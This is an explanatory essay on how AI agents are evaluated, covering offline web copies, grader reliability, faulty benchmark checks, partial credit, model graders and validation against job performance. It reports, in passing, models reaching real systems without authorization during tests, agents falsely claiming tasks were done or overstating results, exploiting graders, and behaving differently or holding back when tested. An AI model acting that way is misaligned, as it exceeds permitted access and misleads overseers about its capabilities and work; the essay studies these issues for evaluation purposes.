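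Open access to the internet can harm people outside the test, too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then built a monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

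An evaluator can replace the live web with an offline copy, a stored collection of pages with its own search engine. The agent can still search, read and compare sources, but it cannot reach real websites. Scores are also easier to compare because the copy stays the same, whereas two models tested a month apart on the live web may not have had the same resources. The evaluator can also search the copy for published answers and remove them before the test, which nobody can do with the whole web.

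How much an offline copy of the web leaves out depends on the job. For the hospital report, an analyst mainly needs the records, software manuals and some articles on waiting times, so a good copy would leave out little that matters. An agent that books flights needs prices that change and forms that respond, and an agent that follows the news needs pages from this morning. Tests of such work need imitation websites, which are expensive to build and usually simpler than real ones. A score from an offline copy would therefore not measure some of the abilities needed on the live web, such as coping with a page that fails to load or a site whose layout has changed.

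Even for tasks that only involve reading, a copy of the web could distort scores in either direction. The right page is easier to find in a small, tidy collection than among millions of bad ones, which would inflate the score of an agent that searches badly. If the collection leaves out a page that a good searcher would have found, that agent's score would be too low. An evaluator could estimate the distortion by giving the same agent a sample of harmless reading tasks with the copy and with closely monitored live access. Old scores from the live web are an unreliable baseline because some may include answers that the agents found ready-made.

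## Grading long pieces of work

There are three main ways to grade an honest piece of work such as the hospital report. An automatic check compares the result with a known answer, such as a 12-minute fall in waiting times. A points scheme gives marks for each step, such as two for removing duplicate records and three for comparing the same months in both years. Or an experienced analyst can read the whole report and judge whether the hospital could act on it.

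Having an analyst read a long report is the most thorough way to grade it, but may also be the least consistent. For example, a report might correctly find that waiting times at a hospital fell by 12 minutes after a triage rule began, but not mention that the hospital hired six more nurses that week. An automatic check of the figure would pass the report. Under a points scheme, it would lose marks only if the scheme's author had thought to include other possible causes. An analyst who noticed the omission would probably reject the report, since the nurses could explain the whole fall, but another might miss the omission or forgive it.

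### Vermont's portfolios

In the school year 1991–92, Vermont became the first US state to build its statewide assessment around portfolios, which are collections of work that students have done during the year. Teachers graded writing and mathematics portfolios by students aged about 10 and 14, giving one to four points on each of several criteria, such as organisation. Students also took a Uniform Test of Writing, in which everyone answered the same prompt. Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, compared the scores that two graders gave the same work. These are the correlations between graders, averaged over the criteria:

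| Work | Grade 4 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics portfolio, best pieces | .33 | .33 |
| Writing portfolio, best piece | .35 | .42 |
| Writing portfolio, the rest | .34 | .43 |
| Uniform Test of Writing | .75 | .67 |

The Spearman-Brown formula implies that Vermont would have needed to average six raters' scores on each fourth-grader's writing portfolio to match the .75 reliability of a single rater's score on the Uniform Test.

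Koretz and colleagues suspected three causes: complicated criteria, poor training and varied tasks. Mathematics graders had to keep 28 definitions in mind, one for each score on each criterion. Some writing teachers had reportedly heard in training that coming within one point was "close enough", a loose standard on a four-point scale. In one sample of three schools, 57 mathematics portfolios contained about 80 different tasks, only two of which appeared in more than one school.

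The criteria are unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because graders agreed much more on the Uniform Test, which they also marked on five criteria. When everyone answers the same prompt, trainers can show graders sample answers that deserve a one, a two and so on. Vermont's graders had to work out for themselves how to apply a general criterion to a poem, a letter or a piece about science.

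Better training seems to help even when tasks vary. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) describes the second year of Vermont's program, when the state controlled training and grading in mathematics more tightly. The correlation between graders' total scores rose from .60 to .72 in grade 4 and from .53 to .79 in grade 8. Some graders marked the same portfolios again two days later. In grade 8, their second total scores correlated at .92 with their own first scores but at only .79 with other graders' scores. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore came from stable differences in opinion, which training can reduce, rather than from tiredness or carelessness.

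The reliability of writing scores improved much less, from .49 to .56 in grade 4 and from .60 to .63 in grade 8. Education Week (1995) reports that the grade 8 figure had reached .69 by 1994. RAND, the research institute that evaluated the programme, suggested in *The reliability of Vermont portfolio scores in the 1992-93 school year* (1994) that more conventional tasks and simpler criteria might help.

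### How much agreement to expect by chance

Trained graders agreed more closely on scripted tasks, in which every student follows the same instructions. *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) studied tasks that took one to three hours. Graders qualified by giving the agreed score to at least 16 of 20 sample answers. On all but one task, two graders gave the same score, out of four, 60% to 75% of the time.

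That sounds no better than Vermont, where mathematics graders gave the same score about 60% of the time. But exact agreement can be misleading when most students get the same score. On one of Vermont's criteria, two graders agreed on 89% of eighth-graders, yet their scores correlated at only .35. Nearly everyone got the lowest score, so graders who handed out the same mix of scores at random would have agreed 85% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

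κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement gives (0.89 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.27, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The variances that Linn and colleagues published imply that two graders' scores for the same scripted task correlated at between .62 and .81. In Vermont's first year, the correlation for a single mathematics piece on one criterion was .34 in grade 4 and .37 in grade 8.

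Noisy grading affects how many students receive each score, as well as how they rank. Vermont's teachers didn't favour their own students, and the average writing scores they gave were almost identical to those from outside graders. But random errors give some students who deserve a middling score a very high or low one. On one mathematics criterion, 17% of fourth-graders received a two, while Koretz and colleagues estimated that only about 8% deserved it. The state average can therefore be accurate even when the number of students below a pass mark is badly wrong.

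If graders had agreed perfectly, the scores still wouldn't have been comparable. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) found in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that teachers had different rules about how much help students could get and how often they could revise. Even after a correction for noisy grading, mathematics portfolio scores generally didn't correlate better with a mathematics test than with a writing test. The scores may have measured how well students wrote about mathematics, or how much their teachers helped.

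Points schemes can be more consistent than overall judgements. *Using portfolios in program evaluation* (2000) compares ways of scoring portfolios in a small programme and reports the highest correlation between graders, .86, when they add up points for separate criteria. Adding up the points helps because some of the errors on individual criteria cancel out. In Vermont, doing this would have raised the correlation for most of the fourth-graders' writing from .34 to .45, which is still low.

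Agents' work should be easier to grade consistently than Vermont's portfolios, because all the agents in a test usually do the same tasks. Graders can therefore train on sample solutions to those tasks, as Linn and colleagues' graders did.

### Software that passes its tests

Software is the main field in which evaluators can grade work without any human graders, by running the agent's program and checking whether it does what it should. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, distinguishes these pass-or-fail checks from wider feedback, such as reviewers' comments and failures once the software is in use.

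METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic checks with overall judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, which came from the person who originally did the work. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts, including four that had passed, and found that the projects could not use any of them without substantial extra work.

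All four attempts that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One didn't do its main job properly. But four is a very small sample. If half of the agent's test-passing work were good enough, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four attempts would fall short. The work also had some value, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch.

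METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects, with automatic tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents built on five models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers didn't tell the reviewers which changes came from AI.

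Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, and the agents' scores averaged 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

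Automatic tests therefore greatly overrated these agents as a source of code that a project could use straight away. They may also have ranked them wrongly. METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon under both ways of grading:

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
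| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models, a difference that tests of what the code does can't detect. The new order is only suggestive, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, which makes these horizons rough. METR is confident that automatic tests give horizons that are much too long, but not that the gap between the two grading methods is growing.

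The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas people normally revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may write better code. The projects were large and well established, with high standards that a small company's internal tool might not need to meet.

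### Faulty checks

Automatic checks can also misjudge whether a task is complete. Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Seven had grading that could pass failed work or fail good work. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability they were meant to test, or couldn't pass despite having it.

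τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that did nothing at all passed these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

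KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated success rates by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed many errors. For example, one common function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every input is negative, a program that always outputs zero will pass.

Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites, once limited how many requests an agent could make, so some agents couldn't finish tasks they might otherwise have completed. But its text matching made scores 5.2% too high.

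If an agent really completes a share *p* of its tasks, its score is

*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *w*

where *m* is the chance that the check fails good work and *w* is the chance that it passes bad work. Suppose *m* is 5% and *w* is 10%. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks scores 27%, and one that completes 80% scores 78%. The weaker agent looks better than it is and the stronger one slightly worse, but they stay in the same order. As long as *m* and *w* are the same for every agent, and add up to less than 100%, a faulty check changes only the level.

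The ranking of agents can change when a grading fault helps some more than others, as when one agent deliberately exploits the grader. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that inadequate tests had misordered 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For the agents in METR's follow-up, bad work passing the tests (*w*) was clearly a bigger problem than good work failing them, if "good" means good enough to merge. When maintainers looked at work that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for only one of 27 problems.

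Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and used it to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while it was still in development. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that this removed 33 percentage points of overestimation. Repairing a benchmark doesn't correct scores already published, so anyone who quotes an old score from one of the ten needs to know which version of the checks produced it.

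In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on eight more benchmark reviews (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

### Partial credit

Even with an accurate pass-or-fail check, an agent that nearly finishes a task gets the same score as one that never starts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference partial credit makes. The benchmark has 77 tasks, and agents built on 15 models had up to three hours per task.

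In 30 of the tasks, the agent has to reproduce a scientific or engineering program that it can't see. It gets six examples of the program's behaviour and writes its own version, which the grader tests on three new cases. A six-stage ladder converts the results into a score between 0 and 1. On these tasks, the average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit.

An average of partial scores is a valid measure, but people could easily misread it. Suppose one agent completes six of ten tasks and makes no progress on the other four, while another gets 60% of the way through all ten. Both average 0.6. A company that needs finished programs would choose the first agent, because the second never finishes one. Someone forecasting AI progress might find the second more interesting, because a small improvement could turn all ten attempts into successes.

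The same caution applies to points schemes for office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. The lost points could be for minor details, or they could include the one mistake that makes an article unpublishable, so the score doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of its work.

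Partial credit is most useful for ranking agents on tasks that are too hard for all of them. Every model failed 24 of Li and colleagues' 77 tasks, so pass-or-fail grading can't rank them on those tasks. Partial credit often can, though every model scored .2 or less on nine tasks. Partial credit can also narrow the gap between agents. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 (counting a score of .95 or more as solved), but their average scores were .69 and .67.

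An agent's own judgment of its work is a poor substitute for either kind of grade. Li and colleagues found that 92% of agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. That figure exaggerates how often agents were wrong, because the software sent an agent back to work after each false claim, so one failed run could produce many. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 claims per unsolved run. Still, its median first claim came after seven minutes, and it left more than half of the tasks unsolved.

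### Research projects

In research, part of the job is to decide what would count as an answer, so an automatic check can cover only some of it. Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes close by choosing a research question with a measurable result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how agents tried to invent a new way of training language models. The comparison was a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. An agent's score was the share of the human method's improvement that it achieved:

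score = (agent's result − starting point) / (human method's result − starting point)

If normal training gets a model to 50% on a test and the human method gets it to 60%, an agent whose method gets it to 51.5% scores 15%, because it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups, so a grader who read only the write-ups would have overrated them.

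Fable 5 did far better at a task that sounds similar. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the best results came from techniques similar to ones already in the literature. A model can therefore achieve 82% or 2% of a human improvement depending on whether the task rewards refining known methods or inventing a new one, and neither result is a good estimate of its general research ability.

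For most research questions there is no such number, so someone has to read the paper. Some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewers often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of all papers, their decisions correlate at .33, the same correlation as between the scores of Vermont's mathematics graders in the first year.

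A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. That would show that the system can sometimes satisfy reviewers, but not how often.

Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave the main question of each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

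The agent did all the engineering without help. Its ideas closely resembled those of the original authors, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. In both projects it spent less than half its budget for using the model. An automatic check of whether the code ran would have missed most of this.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the papers were so poor that such bias hardly matters. The team also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. A bigger limitation is that no people did the task under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and many researchers might also fail to produce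 an acceptable paper in six days. The result suggests that these agents fell short of a top conference's standard on two questions, but it doesn't show how they compare with a researcher who has a week. Newer models may also do better.

### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model instead. It can follow a points scheme or give an overall judgement, and it can grade thousands of reports overnight, but many evaluators don't show whether it grades them well. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share among all such papers could differ.

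Correcting for chance agreement matters most on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 192 of the 1,145 runs passed. A model that failed every run without reading the work would agree with the real checks 83% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

Language models can be useful critics. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews from AI tools while working, and these reviews covered many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The human experts rejected the final papers too, which suggests that the reviewer judged them well, but these results don't show whether it would have recognised a good paper.

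Model graders also make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Caban notes that the audit by Zhu and colleagues found that some made arithmetic errors. Using several models as graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and Caban warns that models from the same provider may share biases. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a model grader before relying on it, to find out how accurate it is, how consistently it grades the same work, how well it agrees with people and whether an agent can trick it.

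That test should cover work by every agent the evaluator wants to compare. Suppose two agents each complete half of their tasks, and the grader passes all the good work. If it also passes 20% of the first agent's bad work, perhaps because that agent writes more confidently, but only 5% of the second's, the agents will score 60% and 52.5%. To discover that the first agent's lead comes entirely from grading errors, the evaluator would need experts to check bad work from both agents.

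## Checking scores against performance on the job

A careful grader can tell how good one hospital report is, but the hospital also wants to know whether its author will still be doing good work in two years. To find out whether exams or projects predict that better, researchers have to test people and compare their scores with how they do on the job. Psychologists have run hundreds of such studies, mostly to help employers decide whom to hire.

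### Knowledge tests, work samples and general ability

A job knowledge test covers what people need to know for a particular job. It is the closest of the common hiring tests to a closed-book exam. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job, such as finding the fault in an engine, so it is the closest to authentic assessment. A test of general mental ability measures reasoning with words, numbers or shapes, whatever the job. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules.

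For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on estimates that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998 of how well each kind of test predicts job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that many of these estimates were too high. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), sets the old and new correlations side by side:

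| Test | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Higher scorer does better on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61% |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| General mental ability, studies since 2000 | – | .23 | 57% |

The last column converts the newer estimate into the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people also does better in the job. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of these tests predicts performance well by itself. Work samples used to rank first but now rank slightly behind knowledge tests, which supporters of authentic assessment would not expect.

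All the figures include corrections that make them higher than the correlations researchers observe. The usual measure of job performance is a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed that ratings have a reliability of .60. Dividing an observed correlation by √.60 gives the correlation with perfectly consistent ratings, according to the attenuation formula from the section on time limits. For job knowledge tests, this raises the correlation from .31 to .40.

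Another correction is for range restriction, and this is where the older estimates went wrong. Suppose a test correlates at .40 with performance among everyone who applies for a job, and an employer hires the half with the highest scores. Among the people hired, the correlation is only about .25, because their scores are more alike. Researchers can undo this with the formula

*r*(corrected) = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

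where *U* is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. Here *U* is about 1.66, and the formula turns .25 back into .40.

But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Their employers hadn't used the test to choose them, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would. The observed correlation would already be close to .40, and correcting it with the same *U* would wrongly raise it to .59. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had routinely worked out *U* from the few studies of applicants and applied it to every study. For general mental ability, this correction alone had raised the estimate from .36 to .51.

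The estimate for work samples fell from .54 to .33 for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues replaced the old figure, which came from a narrative review published in 1974, with one from a more systematic 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. The average observed correlation in those studies was .26, and correcting for unreliable ratings raises it to .33. There was no good reason to correct for range restriction as well, because all but one of the studies tested people already in the job.

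Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter even in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that it matters only if the employer hired at most one applicant in ten, using a test that correlates above .70 with the one under study. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions. If they are wrong, the estimates for knowledge tests and work samples are both somewhat too low, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller than it appears.

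### Why exams about the job do as well as samples of it

The difference between .40 and .33 is too small to show that knowledge tests are better. Different people in different jobs took the two kinds of test, and both estimates are averages over studies that vary a lot. In the middle 80% of settings, the correlation would run from about .23 to .57 for knowledge tests and from .21 to .45 for work samples, so a work sample could easily be the better predictor for a particular job. It would be fairer to give both tests to the same applicants and then track their job performance.

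Sackett and colleagues interpret their results as support for testing samples of the job instead of signs of general traits. The five best predictors on their list are all specific to the job: structured interviews, knowledge tests, work samples, assessment centres (where candidates for management do simulated exercises), and questionnaires about people's past, scored according to which answers have gone with good performance. Measures of intelligence and personality mostly rank lower. An employer should therefore first analyse what the job involves, then design the test around that.

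This supports only part of the case for authentic assessment, because a written exam can be specific to a job without resembling the work. The best predictors all cover subject matter specific to the job, but their formats range from a questionnaire to a day of role-play. An exam about triage, missing records and waiting times might predict a hospital analyst's performance about as well as a simulated report would.

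The comparison also sets a method of testing, the work sample, against something people have, job knowledge. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, points out that a method is different from the ability it measures. A mechanic who finds the fault in an engine is using her knowledge of engines, so a good work sample and a good knowledge test may largely measure the same thing. This would explain why they predict job performance about equally well. It would also make the result a poor guide to AI models, which can learn what the manuals contain without ever having repaired anything.

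The figure of .33 for work samples doesn't show how well a take-home project, such as a three-day unsupervised report, would predict job performance. Work samples add realism to an exam, but most are still short and timed, and an examiner usually watches. A long project might be a better predictor because it tests planning and persistence, or a worse one because it is a single task and somebody else may have written it.

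The comparison also depends on what counts as good performance. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do over months. In the 1980s, the US Army's Project A had soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Such a test, like an exam, measures something close to maximum performance. A supervisor's rating is closer to typical performance, which also depends on effort. Ratings may also cover how helpful someone is to colleagues, which is one suggested reason why general mental ability predicts job performance less well in recent studies. Griebe and colleagues, who pooled 113 of these studies, suspect that manufacturing jobs have given way to work in teams, where reasoning makes up a smaller part of what supervisors rate.

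AI agents may perform differently in tests and at work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and can choose to behave better during tests. It also warns that capable models may hold back in some evaluations. A model's test score could therefore overstate or understate its performance in ordinary use, even on identical tasks.

Employers can combine several kinds of test. Using the newer estimates, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the best weighted combination of six kinds correlates with job performance at .61, compared with .42 for the best single test. Leaving out general mental ability lowers the correlation only to .56, because the other five tests cover most of what it adds. The six didn't include knowledge tests or work samples, but by the same reasoning, an exam and a project should predict performance better together than either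 does alone only if they miss different parts of the job.

### Licensing exams

Exams that decide who may practise law or medicine are harder to check than hiring tests because people who fail never get clients or patients, which is another case of range restriction. If an exam correlated at .40 with the quality of care among everyone who took it, and 80% passed, the correlation among practising doctors would be only about .32. A weak link between doctors' exam scores and how their patients fare could understate how well the exam keeps out people who would have done badly. Researchers would also have to allow for differences in how ill each doctor's patients are.

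A profession with two routes to a licence offers a more direct comparison. New Hampshire lets some law students qualify through a portfolio of work from their studies instead of the usual bar exam. Once both groups are practising, researchers can compare how well they serve clients. Henderson's comparison of law school grades couldn't show this. But students have to apply for the portfolio route, so those who take it may have been more able or more motivated from the start. The comparison would be convincing only if places were assigned at random, for example by a lottery among equally qualified applicants.

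### Why AI benchmarks seem to agree

Nobody gives an AI model a supervisor's rating after two years, so evaluators often check one benchmark against another. If models that do well on short questions also do well on long agent tasks, the cheap test might replace the expensive one. The trouble is that almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models come from different years. Here are six invented models:

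| Model | Year | Short questions | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 28% | 12% |
| B | 2024 | 32% | 8% |
| C | 2025 | 48% | 32% |
| D | 2025 | 52% | 28% |
| E | 2026 | 68% | 52% |
| F | 2026 | 72% | 48% |

The two benchmarks correlate at .97 across all six models. Yet in every year, the model that is better at short questions is worse at long tasks. A company that needs long tasks done in 2026 but chooses by short-question scores will pick F, the model that is worse at long tasks. The correlation is high only because newer models are better at both, just as taller schoolchildren read better because they are older.

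This is range restriction in reverse, and the same formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at .95 over all models, and scores within one generation vary only a fifth as much as scores over all models, so *U* is 0.2. The expected correlation within the generation is then .52. Someone forecasting how much better next year's models will be can use the .95, but someone choosing among this year's models should expect a correlation nearer .52.

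The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October 2024. Both measures show progress speeding up that year, though at different times and by different amounts. This is some evidence that both reflect real improvement, but their rankings of that year's models could still differ.

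Comparisons among models of similar age are more informative, but the few in earlier sections give mixed results. Fable 5 led on tests of knowledge, office work and agent tasks, while GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last when maintainers rather than automatic tests judged the agents' code. These cases are too few to estimate a correlation.

Benchmarks may also overrate how much newer models have improved at ordinary work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is much harder to apply when success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as in choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check, so they tend to test the kind of work that this training improves most.

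Benchmark makers rarely check scores against performance on the job. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with evidence of validity. That evidence could be as modest as an argument that the design captures what users want. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with other benchmarks of the same ability, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers articles up to 2024. Newer agent benchmarks often use more realistic tasks, but their makers still need to check scores against results at work.

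### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes close to a work sample for agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026). People compare each agent's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

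The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results as of July 2026. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised this to 4.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. With 240 projects, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is too large to be luck, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be chance.

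Part of the rise comes from changes in the setup rather than better models. The newer models had stronger scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with the new setup would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

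These results are far below what a software time horizon would suggest. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the freelance projects, although its horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median project. If that horizon applied to freelance work, the model would complete about half of the projects. Even with a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's 95% interval, it would complete about 32% of median-length projects.

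The gap doesn't mean that METR measured software ability wrongly. Many freelance projects involve drawing, animation or sound, and agents have to operate programs designed to be used with a mouse. The standard is also higher. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, so it didn't look professional. Work with a comparable flaw would pass many software tests.

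The length of a freelance project doesn't predict whether an agent can do it, which is the bigger problem for forecasting. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates are flat or slightly higher for projects that take people longer, whereas METR's curve assumes that longer tasks are harder. Transcribing music may be quick for a professional but too hard for current agents, while some digital art takes a person hours and an agent minutes. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to report time horizons for this work. A long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do even a short job in another field.

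The index also offers a clear case of a test that gets the order roughly right and the level badly wrong. To save money, the Center built an AI judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would. It was adjusted to match human judgements of four earlier systems, whose average automation rate was 3.3%. On the newer models it went badly wrong:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
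| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Across all the models, the judge's ranking correlated at .90 with the human one. Much of that may come from the gap between older and newer models, as in the invented example above. GPT-5.5 once submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and this one was no better at using 3D software than the agents it was judging.

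### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies can also observe how agents do on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures, which OpenAI grouped by how long it estimated each task would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
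|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon on real work. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, not far from the 3.6 months reported for METR's own tasks. But GPT-6 Astra could complete METR tasks that take a person about a week. If that means 40 hours, its horizon on METR's test was 18 times as long as the October horizon on OpenAI's work. The test seems much better at forecasting how fast capability on real work improves than the level it has reached.

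Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own code, unfamiliarity alone could explain most of the difference. Real tasks are also messier than test tasks, and a researcher may step in to save time even though the agent would eventually have succeeded.

The improvement since March is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the kind of work they give agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as the models got better, and overstate it if they learned to pick work that suits agents. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping the tasks the same, which is one advantage it has over records of real work.

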